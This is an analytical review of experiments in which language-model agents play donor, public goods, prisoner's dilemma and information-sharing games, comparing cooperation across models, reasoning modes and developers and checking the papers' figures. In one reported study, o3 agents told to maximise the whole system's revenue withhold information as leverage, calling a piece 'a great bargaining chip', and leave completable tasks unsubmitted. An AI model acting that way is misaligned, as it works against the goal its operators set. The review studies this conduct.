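GPT-4o's low giving can also be a sensible response to its partners, since an agent gains little from being generous to stingy ones, and in these experiments every partner used the same model. Vallinder described the only mixed group on record in the interview. It started with four agents of each model and added two of each in every later generation. The group scored slightly higher than GPT-4o alone and declined slightly over time. He thought that the GPT-4o agents first benefited from the others' generosity, and that the others then became less generous in response. He had not tried adding one or two GPT-4o agents to an established Claude group, but expected them to do badly because Claude agents give less to those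 who have given little.

### Later donor games with newer models

Newer models have replaced all three, and no published study appears to have repeated the ten-generation experiment with their successors. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested eight newer models in a donor game without generations. They object that Vallinder and Hughes used a game of finite length, in which self-interested players should never give. This is true of the twelve-round game, but the agents did not know its length.

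Zhu and colleagues made the horizon explicit. In an endless game with alternating roles, a donor who always gives pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again, and so on. With a discount factor γ, this stream is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − …,

which is at least zero when γ ≥ c/b. If everyone shuns an agent after its first refusal, refusing is worth zero, so giving is then at least as good. That requires news of the refusal to spread. The researchers therefore compared agents that knew only their own encounters with agents whose recipients posted a public comment on each donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The game was endless in theory, but each agent decided as donor only four times. These are the shares of decisions in which agents gave, using the researchers' own classification of the models:

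| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 69% |

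Gossip increased giving for every model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models cooperate when it benefits them and refuse when it does not. The results support the claim about refusal better than the claim about cooperation. Reasoning models never gave without gossip, and they mostly refused in games of known length even with gossip, whereas some chat models gave in both situations. But where giving did benefit the giver, the reasoning models averaged 85% and the chat models 87%. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the cleanest comparison because the same model can run with thinking on or off, and the difference there was only 6 points.

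The content of the gossip also mattered. When the researchers replaced comments with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they told the agents which number meant approval. A reputation system needs a shared understanding of its signals as well as a record of them. (Reputation is also one of four mechanisms that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas*, compare across several games.)

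Newer models do seem better at recognising a justified refusal. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, showed 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of people who helped or refused to help someone, and asked whether the donor deserved a good or a bad reputation. Almost all the models approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about bad recipients. In most model families, though not Llama or Gemma, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing, so they increasingly excused donors who refused someone with a bad reputation.

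The researchers then simulated 100 players who judged each other by a fixed norm and imitated successful strategies. Recipients gained five times what donors gave up. When everyone agreed on each player's reputation, cooperation averaged about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. On this measure, the newer models' norms are an improvement. GPT-4o's norm was close to simple standing but did badly because the model sometimes gave a good reputation to donors who had refused good recipients. This fits GPT-4o's poor record in the donor game, though judging a stranger's refusal is a different task from deciding what to give.

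The ranking changed when players held private opinions that could differ. Llama 3.3 70B, whose norm was close to stern judging, had the best result of the tested models when reputations were public, but its norm led to almost no cooperation when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's simpler norm, close to image scoring, still supported a moderate amount. When observers disagree about who is bad, one may consider a refusal justified while another considers it selfish, and their opinions of each other can get steadily worse. Image scoring avoids this because observers only need to agree on what the donor did.

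## Reasoning models in public goods games

In Zhu and colleagues' donor game, switching DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning on or off made little difference when giving benefited the giver. The gap was much larger in two 2025 studies of public goods games, where reasoning models contributed far less than most chat models. Both teams suggest that deliberation leads a model to choose what is best for itself even when that harms the group. Some of their own results don't fit this explanation, and neither does a later experiment in which reasoning models withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves.

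### Keeping a token or giving it away

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The program then multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members of the agent's group.

If all seven agents are in one group, each token an agent gives to the pot returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to that agent, while a token it keeps is worth 1. The agent therefore loses 0.77 tokens for each one it gives, but the group's total rises by 0.6. If every agent gives everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gives. An agent that keeps everything while the other six give everything ends with 20 + (1.6 × 120)/7, or about 47.4 tokens.

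Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group without sanctions and one where agents can spend a second allowance of 20 tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. A reward costs 1 token and gives the recipient 1, so it only transfers tokens. A punishment costs 1 token and takes 3 from the recipient, so it destroys 4. Even light punishment can make free-riding unprofitable. The free-rider above gains 15.4 tokens by not contributing, but loses 18 if each of the other six agents spends one token on punishing it. Each of the six would still earn more by leaving the punishment to the others. Agents keep whatever they don't spend, so they earn 52 tokens a round if all contribute everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes.

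Repetition can give even a selfish agent a reason to contribute. Suppose the other six agents stop contributing for good after one free ride. Ignoring sanctions, contributing earns 32 tokens a round, while free-riding earns 47.4 once and 20 in every later round. By the same calculation as for grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, contributing is at least as good when the chance of another round is at least (47.4 − 32)/(47.4 − 20), or about 0.56. The prompts include the current round number but don't specify a last round, so backward induction doesn't rule out contributing.

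### What the agents contributed

The researchers tested four chat models and three of OpenAI's reasoning models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. They ran each version five times, except o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which they could afford to run only once. The last column below shows what agents would have earned from the same contributions if nobody had punished, which is 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed.

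| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to give 5 or less | Chose the group with sanctions | Earned per round | Without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 | 47.5 |
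| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 | 43.2 |

Every chat model contributed more than every reasoning model. Llama contributed slightly more than the average of 18.3 tokens in the human experiment on which the game is based. However, people used more punishments than rewards, and all the models did the opposite.

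Reasoning and non-reasoning models overlap more in earnings than in contributions. GPT-4o-mini's agents contributed generously but lost so much to punishment that they earned less than o1-preview's. o3-mini's agents at high reasoning effort earned less than they would have if nobody had ever contributed or punished.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four types of behaviour. All four chat models reached high contributions and sustained them. o1-mini's contributions declined to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini consistently gave about half its tokens, regardless of what the others did. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between contributing and free-riding, but this type is based on only one run of each. The term "free-riders" in the paper's subtitle describes the two o1 models well, but not medium-effort o3-mini, which never gave 5 tokens or less.

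For o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, the opposite of what the headline result would predict. This is weak evidence because there was only one run at high effort. Still, o3-mini is the only model in the study whose effort the researchers varied, and all the other comparisons are between models that differ in much more than reasoning.

### What the agents wrote

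The prompts asked every model, including the chat models, to give its reasoning along with its decision. The study therefore compares models trained to reason at length with models that reason briefly on request. GPT-4o then sorted the stated reasons into 15 categories, and one text could fall into several. For decisions about how much to contribute, the main differences were these:

| Share of texts containing | The four chat models | o1-mini |
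|---|---|---|
| An argument for cooperating | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| An appeal to equilibrium or rational self-interest | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| An argument for free-riding | 0.1% | 28.3% |
| Economic reasons of any kind | 86.4% | 92.0% |

The chat models mentioned economic reasons nearly as often as o1-mini but drew different conclusions from them. One Llama agent argued that giving all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong within a single round, because an agent in a group of seven gets back fewer than five of the 20 tokens it gives. Giving could still raise its payoff if it attracts rewards, which the agent went on to mention, or keeps the others contributing. One o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions noted that the others had been giving about 10 tokens and couldn't penalise it, so giving nothing would maximise its payoff. That is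 correct for one round, but it assumes the others' contributions are fixed. The others were copies that reasoned similarly, and o1-mini's groups earned slightly less than the 40 tokens available to a group that never contributes.

Some of Llama's generosity may therefore come from arithmetic errors, and some of o1-mini's defection from calculating correctly but over too short a horizon. o1-mini's contributions also didn't closely follow its incentives. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, a player's net loss per token contributed fell from 0.77 to 0.64, yet o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. This was again a single run.

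### Six games played once

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared pairs of models from the same developer, one with trained reasoning and one without. Most of their games last a single round, so there is no future cooperation to protect. Their public goods game is the four-player version that Willis and colleagues use, with the payoffs multiplied by 100. Each player gets 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does, while a lone free-rider gets 250. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player either keeps 100 points or gives them up so that the partner receives 200. In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has no say.

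They ran each game 100 times per model:

| Model | Points given in the dictator game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 | 42 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 100 | 99 |
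| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32 | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning version was less generous in all twelve comparisons, though the gap varied widely. Claude offers the cleanest comparison because the same model runs with thinking on or off, and its contributions fell by only 6 points with thinking on. DeepSeek-V3, which has no trained reasoning, mostly defected, although it gave 14 of 20 tokens in the repeated game with sanctions.

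The other three games measure whether a model will give up points to punish. In the ultimatum game, a partner proposes a split of 100 points, and the model sets the lowest offer it would accept. Any lower offer leaves both with nothing. In the second game, the model can spend 6 points to take 30 from a partner who failed to return a favour. In the third, it can do the same to a stranger who took points from somebody else. The reasoning versions of GPT-4o and Gemini punished less in all three games. Those of DeepSeek and Claude punished less in the second game but more in the other two. Only two of the four families therefore fit the published abstract's claim that reasoning models "consistently" reduce norm enforcement.

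Li and Shirado also added reasoning to a single model, GPT-4o, which contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly. When it had to write out five or six steps first, its contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 58%.

Longer reasoning pushed GPT-4o towards defection. Its cooperation rate fell from close to 100% to 33%, clearly below the roughly 50% expected if the reasoning had only unsettled its first answer. One example that the researchers describe suggests how this happened. The reasoning begins by clarifying the objective and ends by considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. The prompt had given GPT-4o no objective, so the self-interest came in with the reasoning.

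### Ten rounds in mixed groups

In the repeated version, Li and Shirado tested every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four over ten rounds. The agents didn't know beforehand that they would play again. After each round they learned how many others had contributed, received another 100 points and chose again.

In the first round, GPT-4o contributed about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. Those two rates imply the following average earnings for the round:

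| Group | Each GPT-4o | Each o1 | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 195 | – | 195 |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 | 176.3 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 120 | 195 | 157.5 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 | 138.8 |
| 4 o1 | – | 120 | 120 |

Within any mixed group, o1 earns 75 points more than GPT-4o. If o1 replaces one GPT-4o player, it earns 37.5 points more than GPT-4o would have, and each of the other three players earns 37.5 points less. So if four people each picked a model to play for them, the choice of model would itself be a public goods game.

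In later rounds, GPT-4o contributed less when it played with o1, while o1 contributed more. Their behavior became more alike, but GPT-4o's changed more. Groups with two agents of each model started with 57.5% of agents contributing and ended below 50%. Groups of four o1 agents stayed at around 20% throughout.

The gap in earnings is smaller than it looks. The paper gives average earnings of 3,932 points for all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for all-o1 groups. But under the stated rules, agents average at least 1,000 points over ten rounds even if nobody contributes, so 740 can't be the average per agent. The published figures fit a group's total gain over what its members would have earned by keeping everything, which can't exceed 4,000 points. On that reading, GPT-4o agents finished with about 1,983 points each and o1 agents with about 1,185, so GPT-4o agents earned about two thirds more, rather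 than five times as much.

o1's play in these groups was also not clearly a mistake. Against partners who would stop contributing after one defection, contributing earns at least as much as defecting if the chance of another round is at least (250 − 200)/(250 − 100), or one third. The first prompt described future interaction as uncertain, and o1 had no way to determine whether the chance was above or below one third.

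### Does reasoning find the selfish optimum?

The reasoning models gave points away in the dictator game and refused low offers in the ultimatum game, although a model maximizing its earnings would do neither. In the dictator game, o1 gave 42 points on average and gave nothing in only 16% of trials. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the public good, but it gave away 28 points in the dictator game, and the lowest offer it would accept in the ultimatum game averaged 22 points, more than twice DeepSeek-V3's minimum. It also paid to punish the stranger in all 100 trials, which earned it nothing.

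A reluctance to be exploited would fit these results better. A model that shares in the dictator game loses only what it chooses to give, but one that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma may end up with nothing while its partner gets 300 points. An agent that cares about fairness but expects others to free-ride would share in the dictator game, keep its points in the public goods game and reject low offers. It would also contribute more once it saw others contributing, as o1 did alongside GPT-4o. This is a guess, because Li and Shirado didn't ask the models what they expected of their partners. Alternatively, longer reasoning may be more likely to retrieve the famous textbook answers to the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

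Other studies suggest that reasoning makes models more sensitive to the game they are playing, without consistently raising or lowering cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time. Older non-reasoning models from the same developers had cooperated less reliably, so some of their moves in the prisoner's dilemma may not have reflected the payoffs either. De Melo and colleagues note that the two sets of models also differ in scale and training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared three models with their thinking versions. Thinking improved strategic play in all three pairs, but its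 effect on cooperation varied. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result.

The relationship between model size and contributions also varies by model family. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family reasoned more deeply about opponents and contributed less. In the final round of a public goods game, the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave everything, the 14-billion version gave half, and the 32-billion version gave nothing. In the older Qwen2.5 family, contributions rose from 48% at 7 billion parameters to 79% at 14 billion.

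### Withholding help that costs nothing

The experiment by Yadav and colleagues tests the self-interest explanation most directly, because its agents lose nothing by sending information. A selfish agent would be indifferent between sending and withholding it, so the instruction to maximise the whole system's revenue should be enough to make the agent send it.

The 17% reported for o3 is the number of tasks its group finished as a share of a scripted group's total. Each of the ten agents always has two tasks. A perfectly cooperative agent requests the missing pieces in one round and submits the finished tasks in the next, so over 20 rounds the group can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The scripted group averaged 204 and o3's group averaged 34.4. The rate at which o3 helped others is a separate measure, and was 60% of the requests it received.

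The researchers then tried three changes. They spelled out the best policy in three rules (request everything you need, send what others request, submit at once). They paid senders a bonus of $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of the value of a task. And they hid each agent's revenue from the others, along with public notices and the agent's own earlier private thoughts. The scores below are tasks finished as a share of 204:

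| Model | Requests answered | Ordinary play | With rules | With bonus | With hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 108% | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88% | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 95% | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45% | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66% | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
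| o3 | 60% | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77% | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

(Gemini-2.5-Pro exceeds 100% because it also sent pieces that nobody had requested.)

Reasoning training did not predict which groups did well. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a reasoning model, did best and GPT-4.1-mini, a chat model, did worst, but o3 is also a reasoning model, and its agents finished about 3.4 tasks each when 20 were possible. They did poorly because they treated the exchange as a negotiation, although the environment had no market. The researchers searched the agents' private notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting their own tasks first, and found them in 39% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

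Self-interest still seems to play some part. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, while the explicit rules, which did not change the payoffs, raised it by 83%. If o3 had been maximizing only the system's revenue, a private bonus should have made no difference, except perhaps as a hint that the designers wanted agents to send. But o3 also submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it already held every piece. Neither self-interest nor bargaining explains this, because it reduced o3's own revenue.

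The notes don't explain every failure, either. Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini as unwilling to share, but only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases, so the large number of automatic requests may better explain its collapse.

Some newer models share information without being told to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), a model from the GPT-5.4 family running at low reasoning effort wrote its half of some shared information to a common memory in 48 of 50 trials. Across the nine models tested, a developer's more expensive models were not consistently more likely to do this.

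### Changing what a model reasons about

If the content of the reasoning matters more than its length, changing the content should change cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four repeated dilemmas, including a public goods game. The prompt told agents to aim for long-term rewards and gave a 99% chance of another round, so selfish agents had good reason to cooperate. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, and a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Llama 4 Scout, for example, cooperated 83% of the time in the public goods game when it saw two past rounds and 46% when it saw 80.

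Removing the written reasoning often made the decline smaller, which agrees with Li and Shirado's result for GPT-4o. But reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds helped. The researchers selected examples of it from the public goods game and trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on them. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation then rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the training data.

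The researchers selected these training texts without looking at the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned partly to cooperate and only partly to think ahead. The other games used different names for their options, so it can't simply have memorised which label to pick. Training it on equally forward-looking texts that end in defection would help distinguish the two effects.

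## Twenty-five models from seven developers compared

Most of the experiments described so far compare only a few models, so it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from a model's size, age or developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University, compares 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning or generation does. His data do show large differences between developers, but a model's price tier predicts cooperation about as well.

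### Two groups that never met

The prompts described the payoffs in words, labelled the options with neutral letters, listed the earlier rounds and stated the total number of rounds, usually ten. The sample prompt that Affonso publishes sets no goal, so each model had to choose its own.

Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, with five trials planned for each combination. Nine more expensive frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only scripted opponents, with one trial per combination. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 scripted opponents, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always defect and random play.

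The stated number of trials is inconsistent. The paper gives 51,906 trials in total but 54,560 for the sixteen cheaper models alone, which was probably the planned number. The counts for individual models add up to 47,969 for the cheaper group and 3,937 for the frontier group, and these do sum to 51,906. (The paper's figure of about 3,300 for the frontier group matches the Anthropic and OpenAI models without Google's two.)

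The number of trials in cooperation games also varies among the cheaper models, from 262 for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 616 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Either some combinations are missing, or the table counts a game between two models for only one of them. In both cases, the averages cover different mixes of opponents.

### What the cooperation rate includes

A model's cooperation rate is its average over ten games, according to the note under the published rates, although one figure labels the same numbers as prisoner's dilemma rates. The ten games are four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and one game each about using a shared resource, splitting a restaurant bill, and deciding whether to go to a bar that may be crowded.

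Some of these games are poor tests of cooperation. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 7 points and mutual cooperation earns 3 each. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than two who always cooperate. In the shared-resource game, each player can take up to 50 units and keeps whatever they take, but everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. Two players who take 35 each therefore earn the most they can together, and neither can gain by taking more. Affonso nevertheless describes the best outcome for the group as a harvest well below 70, and a measure that treats restraint as cooperation would rate these players as less cooperative.

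The cooperation rate also depends on the opponents. Against the 13 scripts in the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat would cooperate in about 79% of rounds and grim trigger in about 67%, assuming the scripts without a stated first move open by cooperating. The four frontier Claude models cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time. They opened every game by cooperating, so most of their defections were probably retaliation.

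### Similar skill, different cooperation

These are the cooperation rates of all 25 models, in percent:

| Developer | Cheaper group | Frontier group |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8 (39.3 with thinking) | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.6: 71.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-5.4: 48.4 |
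| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3; 2.5 Flash: 28.5 (26.5 with thinking); 3 Flash: 56.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2; 3.1 Pro: 35.7 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 31.0; R1: 36.6 | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4 | – |
| Mistral | Ministral 14B: 37.5 | – |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9 | – |

The models were much more alike in games that test other skills. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 in coordination games, where players gain by making matching choices, and from 0.54 to 0.90 for strategic depth, which measures how far a player reasons about what others will do. Affonso reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For cooperation he instead reports the 48-fold gap between the highest and lowest rates, but the coefficient calculated from the published rates is about 0.5, roughly five times that for strategic depth.

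This is good evidence that models with similar strategic skill can differ greatly in cooperation, but it doesn't show that capability is irrelevant, because all 25 models could play these games reasonably well. Including models too weak to understand the rules might show a strong relation between capability and cooperation. Affonso also writes that capability benchmarks cannot predict these dispositions, but his tables contain no benchmark scores to compare with the cooperation rates.

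Cooperation in these games also does not measure general kindness. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9% of the time but scored 0.59 on trust, slightly above the 0.57 average for Anthropic's models. Trust measures how much a player gives to a partner who may not return any of it. Models that often cooperated also did not consistently demand less when bargaining over how to divide a sum.

### Developer or tier?

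Affonso cites a table of averages for each developer as evidence for the claim that the developer matters most. The table doesn't show how much variation each factor explains, and some of its averages don't match the rates for individual models. For example, Anthropic's average is given as 55.2%, but the mean of its six rates above is 60.2%.

In a rough comparison based on the individual rates, developer accounts for about 40% of the variation in cooperation among the 25 models, and tier (cheaper or frontier) accounts for 36%. Developer would account for more variation by chance alone, because it has seven categories and tier has two. Among the 20 models from the three developers with models in both tiers, tier accounts for 38% and developer for 36%.

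On average, frontier models cooperated more than cheaper models from the same developer, by 31 points for Anthropic, 19 for OpenAI and 16 for Google. The gap at Anthropic is especially hard to reconcile with the view that a developer gives all its models the same disposition. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's method of training models on a written set of principles may explain their behaviour, though he notes that his data can't establish the cause. Haiku was presumably trained in much the same way as Opus, yet it cooperated 30 points less.

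Tier may not mean capability here, because the two groups also faced different opponents. After the first round, Opus 4.6 was responding to a partner that had just cooperated 72% of the time, while for Haiku 4.5 the figure was 50%. The published conditional rates make it possible to estimate what Haiku would have done with Opus's mix of partners:

| | Cooperation in rounds 2 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, as it played | 37% |
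| Haiku 4.5, if its partners had cooperated as often as Opus's | 51% |
| Opus 4.6, as it played | 68% |

The adjustment removes almost half of the gap between Haiku and Opus. It is rough because partners also respond to how a model treats them, so Haiku's own defections may partly explain why it had fewer cooperative partners. A substantial gap remains because Haiku cooperated after only 68.5% of its partners' cooperative moves, compared with 92.8% for Opus.

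With Opus's partners, GPT-5 Nano would still have cooperated about 2% of the time, because it cooperated after 2.1% of its partners' cooperative moves and 1.0% of their defections. The difference between the two extremes is therefore real, but the 48-fold ratio compares the smallest GPT-5 model with the largest Claude. Within the frontier group, the highest rate was about three times the lowest.

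### Three developers with the same partners

De Melo and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal opponents by having their three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, play against the same scripted partners. Each model played 180 prisoner's dilemmas of 20 rounds. Some partners played a generous strategy that rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection. Others played an extortionate strategy that cooperated just enough to make it worthwhile for the model to cooperate, but kept the larger share. The researchers also told the models about the partner's reputation and showed them a virtual face that reacted to each round.

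Cooperation averaged 57% for Claude, 54% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for Gemini. The partner's strategy affected cooperation far more than the developer did. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Reputation also clearly affected cooperation, which was 62% with partners described as cooperative and 41.5% with those described as competitive.

The models from the three developers thus behaved almost identically on average. The frontier models Affonso tested from the same three companies ranged from 23% to 72%, though only Claude Sonnet 4.6 is clearly the same model in both studies. The prompts also differed, since De Melo and colleagues used instructions and a cover story from an experiment with people and asked the models to explain every decision. A developer's effect on cooperation in one setting may therefore be much smaller in another.

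The task can affect cooperation as much as the prompt does. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers asked models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 28.5% and 35.7% of the time in Affonso's games, but the neutral strategies they wrote almost always cooperated with each other. Claude 4.6's neutral strategies did too, and GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperated with each other 88% of the time.

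Those neutral strategies met only strategies from the same model, which could have helped them cooperate. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 models, including each model with itself, and found that cooperation across four games was higher when similar models met. Most of Affonso's sixteen cheaper models cooperated with other models about as much as with their own copies, or less. He did not test the frontier models against each other.

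### How cooperation changed between generations

Google's Flash models provide the clearest comparison between generations because they are successive versions of one product and played in the same group. Their cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. Cooperation by the larger Pro models fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 to 35.7% for 3.1. The paper summarizes Google's results as a rise, which leaves out this decline in the company's newest model in the study.

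OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation. Affonso describes the change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano as a 33-fold decline, but Nano is also a smaller class of model than Mini. Comparing models of the same class gives a smaller, though still very large, decline:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| Nano | – | 15.1% | 1.5% |

Affonso also warns that an organisation switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". This is wrong, because the defection rate less than doubled, from 49.7% to 93.7%. The factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

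Cooperation does not decline steadily across versions of OpenAI's larger models. Against scripted opponents, GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. The study did not include the full-size GPT-5, which cooperated in every round except the last when Pal and colleagues had it play ten-round games of known length. The very low rates of GPT-5 Mini and Nano are therefore not typical of their whole generation.

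Within each generation, OpenAI's larger models cooperated more. GPT-4.1 Nano, Mini and the full model cooperated at rates of 15.1%, 38.5% and 53.7%, and GPT-5 Mini cooperated more than GPT-5 Nano. The full GPT-4.1 faced different opponents, but Nano and Mini were in the same group as each other in both generations. Affonso suggests that larger models have more capacity to learn the cooperative norms in their training text, while changes in later training shift the balance between cooperating and competing. His data fit this account, but he could not test it because he had no access to the training.

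Turning on reasoning made little difference by comparison. It lowered cooperation by half a point for Haiku 4.5 and by 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two models he tested in both modes.

### Responding to cooperation and defection

Affonso also calculated each model's rates of reciprocation and forgiveness, and the main text describes four types of behaviour. The following examples show how the models fit them:

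| Type | Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Strict reciprocator | GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Strict reciprocator | GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Unconditional defector | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
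| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Seventeen of the 25 models belong to one of these types. The other eight also cooperated more often after a partner cooperated than after a partner defected, but the difference was smaller. They include the most forgiving model in the study, Ministral 14B, which cooperated after 24.1% of its partners' defections.

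The unconditional defectors, including GPT-5 Nano, rarely cooperate, even with a partner that does. Two copies of GPT-5 Nano would therefore earn about 1 point each per round in the standard prisoner's dilemma, compared with 3 each if both cooperated.

The line between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less clear. Affonso separates them by how often they cooperate after a defection, with grudge-holders below 3%. Opus 4.6, a strict reciprocator, cooperated after 8 of 179 defections, and Gemini 3 Pro, a grudge-holder, after 5 of 181, a difference of three decisions. By the stated thresholds, GPT-4.1 should also count as a grudge-holder.

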